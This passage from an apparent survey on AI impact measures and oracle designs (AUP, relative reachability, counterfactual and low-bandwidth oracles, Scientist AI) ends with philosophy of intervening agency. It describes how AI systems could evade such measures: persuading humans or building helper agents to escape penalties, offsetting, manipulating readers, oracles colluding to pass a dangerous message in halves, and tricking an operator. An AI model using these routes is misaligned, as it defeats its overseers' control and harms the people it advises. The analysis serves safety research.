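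If Bob is off, nobody has the correct y-coordinate, so the laser will almost certainly miss even if Alice gives the right x-coordinate. If a random y-coordinate would hit the asteroid once in 10,000 attempts, Alice's correct answer has an R of only 0.0001, and by the same reasoning, so does Bob's. But both are on, and their combined answers save the planet.

This works because neither AI finds out that the other is on. If they were robots that could see each other, Alice would have to act as though Bob were off while watching him work, and her behavior would be unpredictable. Armstrong and Levinstein considered having each AI learn general rules for low impact and follow them whether or not the other was on. But a rule such as "do nothing if the other AI is off, and start a nuclear war if it is on" has low impact when the other AI is off. They found no easy way to exclude such rules.

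Separate advisers could produce a similar effect by accident. If each of 50 chatbots moves the result of a referendum by a tenth of a percentage point, none of them has much impact, but together they move it by five points. Armstrong and Levinstein list this as a known problem and suggest making each AI indifferent to the others' existence and outputs. They describe this as a patch for one issue and don't guarantee that there are no others.

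### Measuring what the agent could still do

Later researchers based their penalties on what an agent would still be able to do after an action. They designed these for *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from how easily an agent can get from one state of the world, x, to another, y:

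Reach(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ]

Here N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ is 0.9 and the agent needs three steps, reachability is 0.9³, or about 0.73. If the agent can never reach y, reachability is 0. If γ is 1, reachability is the highest probability with which the agent can reach y.

The *relative reachability* penalty is the average loss of reachability in the current state s compared with a baseline state s′:

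d(s; s′) = average over all states z of max(Reach(s′; z) − Reach(s; z), 0)

At each step, the agent receives its task reward minus this penalty multiplied by a scaling factor, β. Breaking a vase is penalized because it makes every state with that vase intact unreachable, and breaking 100 vases is penalized more because it makes many more states unreachable. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, gives the maximum penalty in both cases, so after breaking one vase the agent has no reason to spare the others.

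Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. In their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), the designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its task. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect on goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Later rewards count for less. If ∅ means doing nothing, then

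penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent maximises

task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose doing nothing would leave the agent able to earn 10 on one goal and 20 on another, while an action would change these to 4 and 26. The penalty is 6 + 6 = 12, and dividing by 30 gives 0.4. Gains count as well as losses because an agent that avoids being shut down, for example, becomes better able to achieve almost any goal.

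The auxiliary goals can be random. Accidents such as breaking a machine tend to affect many goals at once, so Turner and colleagues hoped that random goals would also protect goals the designers forgot to specify. Five random goals were enough in their tests.

### How the baseline affects advice

Both penalties need a baseline, and a poor choice gives the agent strange incentives. When Krakovna and colleagues used the starting state as the baseline, their agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a diner from eating it, because eating it would be irreversible. An adviser with this baseline might try to stop the official from changing her mind, even if she had good reasons.

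When the baseline was a world where the agent had done nothing from the beginning, several versions of the penalty led to *offsetting*. The agent earned its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put it back on the belt to break, because it would have broken without the agent. Similarly, an adviser might earn its task score by telling a city to evacuate, then announce that the warning was a false alarm, since the city would probably not have evacuated without it. Naiff and Goel warn that reversing an old change can do severe harm if people have since made decisions based on it. Here, residents would return to their homes just before the flood.

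Turner and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing for that step only. Once the agent has acted, people's responses become part of the baseline for the next step, and the agent gains nothing by reversing them. They chose this *stepwise* baseline partly to allow for the responses of other agents, such as humans. But it also means that the penalty can count an answer's effect on its reader only at the step when the system gives the answer.

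### After the system has stopped

Neither paper applies its penalty to a system that answers a question and then stops, so we have to infer from their formulas how the penalties would score the flood.

Under AUP, if giving an answer ends the episode, every answer has a penalty of λ, regardless of its content. Most of the argument for this comes from Turner and colleagues. Once an episode ends, the agent can't pursue any of its auxiliary goals, so every Q-value is zero. Ending the episode therefore reduces the Q-values by the full amount they would have had if the agent had done nothing. AUP divides the reduction by that same amount, which gives exactly 1, and multiplies the result by λ.

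With their default λ of 0.67, the plain answer scores 1 − 0.67 = 0.33 and the hedged answer scores 0.13. Silence scores 0 if it keeps the system running, so the adviser returns "evacuate" for any λ below 1 and nothing for any λ above 1. An answer that drowned the city would have the same penalty as one that saved it. If the system stops whether or not it answers, the Q-values are zero regardless of its output.

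The relative reachability penalty depends on how the designer models the world after the system stops. If the model treats stopping as a final state from which the system can reach nothing, the content of the answer again makes no difference to the penalty. If the model lets the world continue while the system does nothing, a state is reachable if the world gets there without the system's help, so the official's decision counts toward the penalty.

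Suppose γ is 1 and the only two states are "the city evacuates" and "the city stays". Their reachabilities are 0.2 and 0.8 after silence, and 0.9 and 0.1 after the plain answer. Only reductions count, so the plain answer's loss is 0.7 for "the city stays" and 0 for "the city evacuates", an average of 0.35. The hedged answer's average loss is 0.05. This version includes the official's response, but it again gives a lower penalty to an answer that she mostly ignores.

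### Effects that come too late

If the system keeps running after it answers, the penalty can still miss a decision that comes much later. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase is intact immediately afterwards, so comparing the two states at that moment doesn't detect the damage. By the time the vase breaks, the stepwise baseline already includes the broken vase. Much the same can happen with an answer in an official's inbox, because by the time the official acts on it, the baseline already includes that decision.

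Both papers address this by predicting what happens if the agent acts and then does nothing for a while, and comparing that with what happens if it does nothing throughout. The planning agents in Turner and colleagues' tests made the comparison at the ninth step. Krakovna and colleagues point out that comparing at a single step misses effects that occur after it, and their version includes every later step, giving each less weight the later it comes.

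Nine steps were enough for the small worlds in those tests. For an adviser, even the version that includes every later step can give human decisions very little weight. Turner and colleagues' tests used a discount factor of 0.996 per step. If each step lasts one second, an effect that begins after 20 minutes has a weight of less than 1%, and an official may take longer than that to consult a colleague.

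A designer could use longer steps or a discount factor closer to 1, but the agent would then need a model that predicts what people will do over hours or months. Turner et al. and Krakovna et al. gave their planning agents or baselines a perfect model of a very simple world, but nobody has a perfect model of how an official will behave.

### Other people's abilities don't count

AUP and relative reachability measure changes in what the agent itself can do, so a reader's decision affects the penalty only if it changes the agent's own options. Naiff and Goel call such measures *indexical* and describe how an agent can get around them. An agent that isn't allowed to gain power can build a second agent, which the penalty doesn't cover, to gain the power instead, or it can convince a human to do what it wants.

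Suppose an AI adviser persuades a mayor to take control of the region's water supply. The mayor gains power, but the adviser can still only print text, and its ability to achieve its auxiliary goals may hardly change. The penalty would reflect the mayor's new power if the model predicted that he would use it on the adviser's behalf. It would not count any harm he did for his own purposes, unless that harm also affected the adviser's ability to achieve its auxiliary goals.

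Persuading someone else to act can help an agent avoid a penalty for gaining abilities, but not one for losing them. If damaging something would reduce the agent's abilities, it does so no matter who causes the damage. A penalty on the state of the world, such as Armstrong and Levinstein's first formula, also avoids the problem because it counts a change regardless of who makes it. Naiff and Goel leave open whether a restricted system, such as an oracle or a language model, could bypass impact measures, and suggest trying to prove that it couldn't.

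### Test worlds without readers

Both penalties did well in tests. The full version of AUP passed all five of Turner and colleagues' tests, and Krakovna and colleagues found that both measures avoided the bad behaviour in their three main test worlds when combined with the stepwise baseline. But the test worlds are small grids in which agents move around and push things, so they can show whether a penalty protects vases and crates but not how it affects advice.

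| Test world | Person in it | What the agent might do to them |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | Someone pacing back and forth | Bump into them |
| Interference | Someone in the path of a moving pallet | Stop the pallet from reaching them |
| Sushi | A hungry diner | Take away their food |
| Options, Correction, Offset, Vase and Box | Nobody | Nothing |

In Turner and colleagues' worlds, the agent can move up, down, left or right, or do nothing. It can block the pallet, but it can't send the person a message saying the pallet is late. The people in these worlds don't read anything, so their beliefs never affect what happens.

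Later tests used more complicated worlds. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced tests based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die according to the state of their neighbours. It concluded that both penalties needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) found that AUP avoided many side effects in four SafeLife tasks with just one random auxiliary goal. This makes AUP look more practical. SafeLife's worlds include effects that take time to spread, but they contain no people who could misunderstand a warning or decide to ignore it.

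More recently, Overman and Bayati adapted AUP's form of penalty to language-model agents in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026). They tested it on code edits and text games, neither of which involves a real person deciding whether to take advice.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) cites two papers by Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith about effects on beliefs, which they call "epistemic side effects". *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) goes further and argues that what matters for ethics and safety is the impact an AI agent has through its interactions with humans and other agents. To test a penalty for this kind of impact, researchers would need an environment with readers who sometimes follow an answer, sometimes ignore it, and might not decide until long after the system has stopped.

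## Designs that narrow the route through people

Several other designs change what the system is rewarded for, or what it can return, so that it gains less by influencing people. They don't try to measure or penalise impact.

Most of these designs remove a system's incentive to influence people, but its outputs can still affect what people do. An official who reads "evacuate" may order an evacuation even if the system that returned the word gained nothing from it.

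### Rewarding only unread answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed the *counterfactual oracle*, which earns a reward only in the rare cases where nobody reads its answer. Someone asks it to forecast a quantity F, such as the number of deaths in a flood, and it returns a number, o. A random draw then determines whether anyone will read o. Usually the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then read the answer. Occasionally the draw produces an *erasure event*, E, and the answer stays hidden from everyone while an automated system waits for the true value of F and scores the answer against it.

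The reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there isn't, and S is a proper scoring rule such as −(F − o)². Writing E(…) for an expected value and P(E) for the probability of an erasure, the best answer follows in four steps:

1. The reward is zero without an erasure, so the expected reward is P(E) × E(S(F, o) | E).
2. The oracle can't influence the random draw, so P(E) is fixed, and the best answer is the one that maximises E(S(F, o) | E).
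3. Nobody reads the answer after an erasure, so changing o can't change F. Under this condition, a proper scoring rule makes an honest forecast the best one.
4. With squared error, E(S(F, o) | E) = −(E(F | E) − o)² − Var(F | E). The variance doesn't depend on o, and the first term reaches its maximum of zero when o = E(F | E).

The best answer is therefore the forecast for a world where nobody reads it. A message that would persuade people to release the oracle earns no reward, because the oracle is scored only on answers that nobody reads. In the bank-run example, a forecaster scored on accuracy did best by announcing that a run was certain, which caused one. A counterfactual oracle would instead report how likely a run is if the newspaper prints no forecast.

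Erasure also solves the problem in the two-drug example, where a forecaster improved her score by steering a doctor away from the better drug. Only unread forecasts count toward her score, and these can't affect which drug the doctor prescribes. She therefore does best by reporting honestly on both drugs, provided the doctor sometimes prescribes each one without seeing her forecast.

### The world where nobody reads the forecast

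Suppose the flood official asks a counterfactual oracle for the expected number of deaths. The oracle correctly returns 404, the expected toll if she gets no answer. If reading that figure alarms her as much as a plain "evacuate" would, the expected toll falls to 68, so the forecast she read is almost six times too high.

She might also mistake 404 for the toll if she does nothing, which is 500. The oracle's figure averages the tolls for her two possible decisions, weighted by how likely each is on a night when she gets no answer. She would avoid this problem by asking about the height of the river, which her decision doesn't change.

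Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this gap by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a public forecast, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. When the public read the forecast, profits followed the partly self-confirming rule from the earlier company example. The network learnt only from erased episodes, and its error in those episodes fell to zero. Its error stayed above zero when people read the forecasts, because it was still predicting the profits companies would make without a public forecast. If it predicted those profits exactly, the rule would make each company's actual profit 30% higher than the published forecast, giving a mean squared error of about 19.

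The experiment confirms that a network trained with this reward learns the behavior the proof implies. It doesn't test whether the design prevents manipulation, because a formula simulated the investors and the network could output only a number.

Training this way is also slow and sometimes harmful. If one answer in 100 is subject to erasure, the oracle gets one training example for every 100 questions. Each erasure withholds an answer that someone wanted. If going without it leads to 336 more expected deaths, as silence did in the flood, a 1% chance of erasure adds more than three expected deaths per flood. A designer could avoid most of this harm by erasing answers to less urgent questions, but the oracle would then get fewer training examples about floods.

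### Limits on the questions

The automated system must be able to score an answer that nobody has read. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure and the result reaches the scoring system. Questions about what would be wise or fair are even harder to use, because no later measurement settles them.

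Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, though the person who asked will be tempted to. If E₁ and E₂ are the erasure events for the two oracles, the first oracle's best answer is E(F | E₁), the forecast for a world where nobody reads that oracle's answer. But if people turn to the second oracle whenever the first one's answer is erased, they still read a forecast in that world. They wanted E(F | E₁, E₂), the forecast for a world where they read neither answer. They can safely ask one oracle several questions at once if a single draw erases all the answers together.

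Rival companies could have the same problem even if no one asks twice. Suppose two oracles forecast the same market and each has an independent 1% chance of erasure. In 99% of the episodes that train one oracle, investors are reading the other's forecast, so each learns to forecast a market that the other has influenced. The companies could prevent this by sharing a random draw, but they would have to agree to do so.

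The proof also assumes that the oracle aims only at the reward for the current question. In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Dai (2019) describes the design in ordinary machine-learning terms, with the erased episodes as the training data. Training on these episodes favours accurate forecasts, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained system has no aims beyond the current question. A contributor to the forum discussion *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* suggested that this may be hard to ensure.

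Developers could also bring the motive back by accident. If a company trains ten counterfactual oracles and keeps the one whose published forecasts were most accurate, it rewards forecasts that came true because people read them, even though the training reward never did. The selection step in Krueger and colleagues' experiments had a similar effect on learners that were supposed to ignore the future.

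### Leaving one path out of the reward

Erasure doesn't suit every system. A news recommender, for example, learns from what people click on, so people have to see its recommendations. Farquhar and colleagues propose a more selective method, the *path-specific objective*, which leaves out only the part of the reward that comes through a protected variable, such as the user's preferences. They call a variable *delicate* if it is hard to specify a good reward for it and deliberate action can easily harm it. Preferences qualify because few designers would want to specify which ones people ought to have.

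The earlier example of political posts has a small enough diagram to work through. A post affects clicks directly and through the user's mood:

post → click

post → mood → click

A path-specific objective keeps the direct arrow but scores each post as if it had not affected her mood. If a is the post and ā is some default post, the score is

score(a) = E(clicks on a, with her mood as ā would have left it)

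The table uses the click rates from that example, in which political posts make the user angry and she clicks on them more often when angry. The default is an apolitical post, which leaves her calm.

| How the recommender scores posts | Political | Apolitical | What it shows her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clicks | 50% | 40% | Political |
| Path-specific | 30% | 40% | Apolitical |
| Path-specific, if she clicks on 45% of political posts when calm | 45% | 40% | Political |

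In the second row, making her angry no longer raises the score, so the recommender shows her apolitical posts. The last row changes one number, so that she now likes political posts enough to click on them when calm. The recommender shows them to her and she gets angry anyway, which has no effect on the score.

This objective gives the recommender no reason to keep her mood constant, unlike a penalty for changing it. If an event in her own life makes her angry, the recommender can take that into account.

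Farquhar and colleagues illustrated this flexibility with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melted. A person stood on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushed him in and took the short path for a reward of 10, while the path-specific agent took the long path for a reward of 1. In another version, random moves sometimes pushed him in. The path-specific agent then took the short path, because its score now treated his being in the river as given. The objective would have given it no reason to pull him out.

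They also tried the method in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, treating readers' preferences as the delicate variable. Preferences drifted more slowly than under ordinary training, and the method caused no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. Preferences still drifted because the simulation makes readers more interested in whatever they see, so even a recommender that chose articles at random changed them. Accurate recommenders changed preferences faster because they showed each reader the same topics more often.

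To use a path-specific objective outside a simulation, a company would have to estimate what a user would have clicked on if she had been in a different mood. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments generally can't reveal such effects over several steps, so an estimate needs further assumptions. They suggest simulating a trustworthy default recommender, assuming a rule for how preferences change naturally, or freezing preferences at their current value. All three worked about equally well in their test, but the researchers had built the simulated readers and knew their exact preferences.

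Choosing what to protect is harder for an adviser than for a recommender. If the official's beliefs are the protected variable and the adviser's reward is the quality of her decision, the objective excludes the effect of advice on her beliefs, which is how good advice improves decisions, so an informative answer would score no better than one that tells her nothing. Scoring the forecast against the river gauge avoids this problem, but that reward does not depend on her beliefs even without the protection.

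### An agent in a sealed room

A person can also judge an answer before it affects the outside world. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe an agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. If he presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn no reward. The agent is *myopic*, meaning it maximises only the reward for the current episode.

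The outside world can change only after the operator leaves, when the agent's rewards for that episode are already final. Gaining money or influence outside therefore can't help the agent. The operator is present so that people can set tasks no program could score, such as proposing a research agenda, and not as a safety measure.

However, the agent has to learn how its world works, and it could learn something false that fits its experience. For example, it might conclude that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory contains, instead of what the operator typed. It could then have a reason to trick the operator into starting something outside that would later alter the memory. Cohen and colleagues therefore warn against inferring good behaviour from a reassuring causal diagram.

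Their remedy is to make the agent favour models that need little memory during an episode. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a model's initial probability by β, a number below 1. A model of the room alone should need less memory than a model of the room and the changing world outside. They prove that the agent eventually settles permanently on models in which its actions can't affect its current rewards through the outside world, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

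The proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate model that includes such outside effects needs more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues report, as preliminary evidence, that memory use increased with the size of the environment among better-than-median programs on a public leaderboard of learning tasks. The result also does not establish how the agent behaves before it settles. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, still offers only informal arguments about that period. No one could run the agent as described, because it would have to simulate the whole world many times over.

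Even if everything works, the operator's opinion still affects the reward. If a correct but dull solution would convince him 70% of the time and a clever mistake 90%, the agent does better with the mistake. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has an incentive to be convincing, and that correctness matters only as far as the operator can recognise it. They argue that this failure isn't dangerous, because people can find the mistake, learn from it and ask the agent in a later episode for the best argument against its next proposal.

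That reply depends on people finding the mistake before they act on it. An operator who leaves the room with a faulty proof has time to check it, but one who leaves with a faulty flood evacuation plan may not discover the error until the flood. The agent would gain nothing from the flood, but its answer would still have affected the world outside the room because the operator believed it.

### Choosing from a short list

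Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, limits what the oracle can say without removing its motive. The oracle has to choose its answer from a fixed list that its designers believe contains nothing dangerous. The list might be just "yes" and "no", or every message that the designers think is too short to do harm.

People read the answer and act on it before the oracle gets its reward. For a question about which stock on a list will perform best, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest

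R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of stocks and r(o) is the chosen stock's eventual rank. With five stocks, naming the best one earns 1, the second best 0.75 and the worst 0. If investors buy whatever the oracle names, their purchases can improve its rank, so the oracle has an instrumental control incentive on what they do.

To limit this, Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions that are *top answer preserving*. If ∅ is a blank answer and o′ ranges over the list, the condition is

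arg max E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = arg max E(R(o′))

The left side is the answer that would score best if nobody read it, and the right side is the one that scores best when people do. For an example with invented numbers, suppose the list contains three companies and the reward is simplified to 1 for naming the best performer and 0 otherwise.

| Company | Chance of performing best if the oracle names nothing | Chance if the oracle names it |
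|---|---|---|
| Large | 50% | 52% |
| Medium | 30% | 35% |
| Small | 20% | 80% |

A few purchases are enough to move the small company's price. The oracle therefore names the small company, although the large one was the most likely winner, so the question isn't top answer preserving. If naming the small company raised its chance of winning to only 40%, the oracle would name the large one. The condition allows an answer to affect the market, as long as the effect doesn't change which answer is best.

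Restricting an oracle to a list of answers limits how much information it can give, but even a one-word answer can do great harm. During a flood, a yes or no to "Should I evacuate?" can't hide the plans for a weapon, but a wrong "no" could lead to hundreds of deaths. Designers need to consider what people will do after each answer, as well as what the answer contains.

Answers that are safe separately may be unsafe together. Two oracles might each choose from a list of household cleaners that are safe to use alone, but if one picks bleach and the other picks ammonia, anyone who mixes them will produce a toxic gas. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits to answer, when the designers trust messages of only 5 bits. The designers could ask two oracles for half of the answer each. If nobody can check the first half before seeing the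 second, both oracles can gain by supplying halves of a dangerous message.

The designers can avoid this by checking and scoring the first half before they ask for the second. For the same reason, each oracle's reward must cover only its next answer. An oracle rewarded over a long series of questions could spread a harmful message across answers that each look harmless.

The design does allow questions that a counterfactual oracle can't easily handle, such as which of several research projects to fund. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the oracle's choice and a randomly chosen project, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice does. They allow the comparison to be a matter of opinion. But the reward then depends on what the assessors believe, so a project that impresses them could score better than one that achieves more.

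### Scientist AI

A more ambitious approach is to train a system that does not try to bring about particular outcomes. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to act and the pursuit of goals. Their Scientist AI is meant to be intelligent but have no goals, and to act only by reporting probabilities. One part proposes theories that explain the data, and another uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true.

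An AI system can learn goals from human writing as well as from rewards, since much of what people write is meant to persuade. The design therefore has the system treat "someone wrote that the dam is safe" as an observation and separately estimate the probability that the dam is safe. An engineer's wish to reassure the public can then help explain why he wrote the sentence, without the system learning to imitate him.

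In 2026, Bengio and colleagues added a requirement they call *consequence-invariant training*. Training may not favour one version of the predictor over another because of what happens after people use it. This rules out training on thumbs-up ratings and keeping whichever version made the most accurate published forecasts. Developers can add later events to the data for a new training run, but only as further observations to explain. In the hospital example, the new data would need to record that doctors withdrew treatment after seeing a forecast. Otherwise the next predictor could still treat a self-fulfilling forecast as a correct one.

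The predictor can also answer questions about a world where its output has no influence, such as one where someone deletes it immediately. A counterfactual oracle's operators occasionally create such a world and can check the forecast, while the Scientist AI only reasons about it. The 2025 paper warns that an imagined world that contradicts the training data has zero probability, so any answer about it is consistent with the rules of probability. A hidden goal could then influence the answer.

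When several forecasts would each come true once announced, ordinary code outside the predictor chooses between them by a written rule that people can inspect. In the bank-run example, the code might follow a rule to publish the forecast of a 10% risk rather than the equally self-fulfilling forecast of 90%. This answers part of Heitzig's objection, since the trained system no longer makes the choice, but whoever writes the rule is choosing an outcome for the depositors.

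### Checking the effect separately

An answer from a system without goals can still do harm, so the 2026 design relies on its guardrail to check the answer's effect separately. The guardrail withholds an answer if it raises the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm, by more than a threshold, α. Suppose the harm is a failure to evacuate, which has a probability of 0.8 if the official gets no answer. If the answer "stay put" would raise this to 0.98, the log-odds would rise by about 2.5, and a guardrail with α = 1 would withhold the answer.

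However, the guardrail uses the same predictor. If the predictor wrongly estimates that the river will stay low, it may return "stay put" and also rate that answer as harmless. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Scientist AI as one component of a wider system that also needs independent verification and operational controls, which could include having a person check the river level.

Bengio and colleagues' main safety result concerns goals that arise by accident in training. It has the form

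P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among candidates that fit the data equally well, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because the harms they have in mind require many wrong answers that fit together, and that C is modest because nothing in training rewards those answers. But their paper gives only requirements for the step that labels the training text, not a finished method.

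This reasoning is strongest for elaborate harms, such as a coordinated campaign to mislead thousands of officials, because they are unlikely to happen by chance. A single wrong forecast on the night of a flood could be an honest mistake, which Bengio and colleagues exclude from the result. They also exclude deliberate misuse and the combined behaviour of several predictors.

### Objections to a predictor without goals

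A LessWrong post, *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, argues that Scientist AI could give dangerous answers without having any goals. If asked how to cure cancer, it might return steps that include building an AI agent to do the work. Bengio and colleagues rely on the guardrail to address this, and it would have to detect the danger in a plan that someone else will carry out.

The post also argues that a system can't work out what causes what unless it acts on the world or starts with causal assumptions. A commenter replied that good assumptions are easy to find, since causes generally come before effects and people are usually right when they describe causes. The response was that such a system would be indexing human knowledge rather than doing science. The 2025 plan addresses this by having the system suggest informative experiments for people to carry out, then adding the results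 to its data. But the system then learns by getting people to act, and Bengio and colleagues want a guardrail on the experiments because some could be dangerous or unethical.

Competition is a more practical objection. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay on gwern.net, argues that systems limited to answering will be worse than agents at both thinking and acting, so people who use agents will outcompete those who don't. In an interview recorded in April (Wiblin 2026), Bengio said he believed the honest predictor could become the basis of a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the approach would be so sound in practice and fear that it will arrive too late to matter. The proofs in the 2026 paper on the predictor don't cover the safety of agents built on the predictor.

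A user could also build such an agent without the designers' help. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe someone who repeatedly asks the system what an agent would do to achieve a goal and has software carry out each answer. A person who followed every answer without thinking could take the place of the software. The predictor would still have no goal of its own, but the person and the predictor together would pursue one.

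## Whether a person's free choice makes the effect theirs alone

A person who carries out every answer without thinking does little more than relay the system's output to the world. But most readers do think about the answers, and some refuse to act on them. When the flood official reads "evacuate", weighs the advice and gives the order, it is natural to say that she evacuated the city and that the adviser only informed her. Lawyers and philosophers were arguing about this way of speaking long before AI advisers existed, mostly using examples of murderers, arsonists and careless employees.

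### A free act as a break in the chain

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the view its best-known defence in *Causation in the Law* (1959). Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, describes their starting point, which was that courts decide legal causation using distinctions people already draw in ordinary life. A fire needs both a match and oxygen, but people name the match as the cause. A deliberate human act gets similar priority. If a gardener leaves petrol in an open shed and a stranger uses it to burn the house down, people say the stranger did it, even though the fire also depended on the gardener's carelessness. (Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, argues that experimental psychology supports this part of their theory.)

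*Accountability and Intervening Agency* (Bazargan-Forward, 2016) calls this rule the *voluntary intervention principle*: a person who acts first is normally not criminally responsible for a harm if someone else then causes it through a "free, deliberate and informed" act, intending the harm or recklessly risking it, and the two weren't acting in concert. Lawyers call the later act an *intervening act* and say it breaks the chain of causation.

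The jurist Glanville Williams, who defended this view in 1989, was making a claim about who should answer for a result, not about whether free acts have causes. According to du Bois-Pedain (2021), in *Novus Actus and Beyond*, he accepted causal explanations of human behaviour and thought judges could consider them in sentencing.

The principle doesn't apply when the later person was deceived or badly misinformed. Suppose the adviser misreads the gauge and tells the official to stay put, and she believes it. Her decision wasn't informed, so it doesn't break the chain of causation. The principle therefore does little to excuse wrong answers, and the dispute is mainly about accurate ones.

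Someone who acts under threats or severe stress doesn't break the causal chain either, but it is hard to say how few options make an act involuntary. *The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn, 2008) discusses Serena Olsaretti's proposal that an act is non-voluntary if a person does it because she has no acceptable alternative. An accurate flood warning can put an official in that position, since letting 500 people drown isn't acceptable. On this definition, the evacuation becomes less voluntary as the reasons in the warning become more decisive. Glanville Williams's version avoids this result because it counts only pressure that comes from the earlier person's conduct, and here the pressure comes from the river.

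He also required the person who acts later to be of responsible age and sound mind. A twelve-year-old or a man in a psychotic episode doesn't meet this condition, and a chatbot often can't detect whether its user does.

Inducement is the exception that matters most for advisers. Hart and Honoré distinguished giving someone a reason to act from giving her an opportunity. The gardener gave the stranger an opportunity, but a man who talks his neighbour into burning the house down gives her a reason, and he can share responsibility for the fire even though she chose freely. Bazargan-Forward draws a similar line between enabling and motivating, and suspects that it matters morally but leaves the question open. A recommendation such as "evacuate" gives an official a reason to act, while a map of flood depths mainly enables her to plan, so a recommendation is closer to inducement than to providing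 an opportunity.

### Causing someone's voluntary act

The philosopher Joel Feinberg saw nothing mysterious in one person causing another's voluntary act. In *Causing Voluntary Actions* (1966), he argued that the more *expectable* an act is, the less likely it is to break the causal connection, whether or not it is voluntary. Du Bois-Pedain takes this to cover both what people generally tend to do and what the first person expected from what he knew about the second.

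Feinberg also compared influencing someone to pulling a trigger. If a slight stimulus is enough, most of the explanation for what follows lies in the person who reacts, but more of it lies with whoever supplied the stimulus if a very strong one is needed.

These ideas can conflict. Suppose an official orders a city evacuated whenever she sees the word "rain". Her reaction is easy to predict, which is a reason to attribute the evacuation to the forecast, but it takes very little to trigger, which is a reason to attribute it to her own nerves. Du Bois-Pedain argues that an easy trigger is no excuse for someone who consciously exploits it. A forecaster who mentions rain to get the city evacuated therefore can't use her nerves as an excuse, though one who mentions it because it will rain can.

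Michael Zimmerman argued in *Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility* (1985) that having a person in the middle of a causal chain does not in itself reduce the responsibility of the person who started it. People are often harder to predict and control than objects, which can reduce the earlier person's responsibility. On this view, an equally unpredictable machine would reduce it just as much.

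Bazargan-Forward gives two cases that support this. In one, a construction worker carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal drives it and damages property. In the other, the worker forgets to set the bulldozer's parking brake before a storm, and the wind pushes it into something. He was careless both times, and the vandal's involvement doesn't make his carelessness any less bad.

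The worker's mistake was already wrong because of the risk. Giving an accurate answer may not be wrong in itself, so a better test is whether someone can be to blame for what another person does with the truth. Blomberg (2023) argues in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action* that someone can. In the paper's example, a criminal named Stringer wants a man named Mouzone dead. Stringer knows that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, and that Omar thinks the death was an accident. He tells Omar the truth, knowing there is an 80% chance that Mouzone will die as a result, and Omar freely decides to kill Mouzone and does so.

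Blomberg compares this with a case where Stringer shoots Mouzone himself, also with an 80% chance of success. In both cases, Stringer intends the death, foresees how it will happen and causes it in that way. Blomberg concludes that Stringer is fully blameworthy in both, although Omar is also fully blameworthy in the first. He adds that in every legal system he knows of, Stringer would face no liability for telling Omar the truth.

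One objection is that Stringer's hold over Omar is too fragile to count as control, since Omar, unlike a bullet, might see a police car outside Mouzone's house and go home. Blomberg replies that the fragility doesn't matter if Stringer can foresee the result. He cites the philosopher David Lewis, who was inclined to think that someone much better than others at predicting fragile chains of events can kill in ways they cannot. By the same reasoning, a system that knew how apricots at breakfast would affect the capricious voter's choice could use them to decide the election.

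### Jim and the captain

The moral philosopher Bernard Williams resisted treating people as links in a causal chain. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), he imagined a traveller called Jim who arrives in a town where soldiers are about to execute twenty villagers. The captain offers Jim, as a guest's privilege, the chance to shoot one villager himself. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen will go free, and if he refuses, a subordinate named Pedro will kill all twenty.

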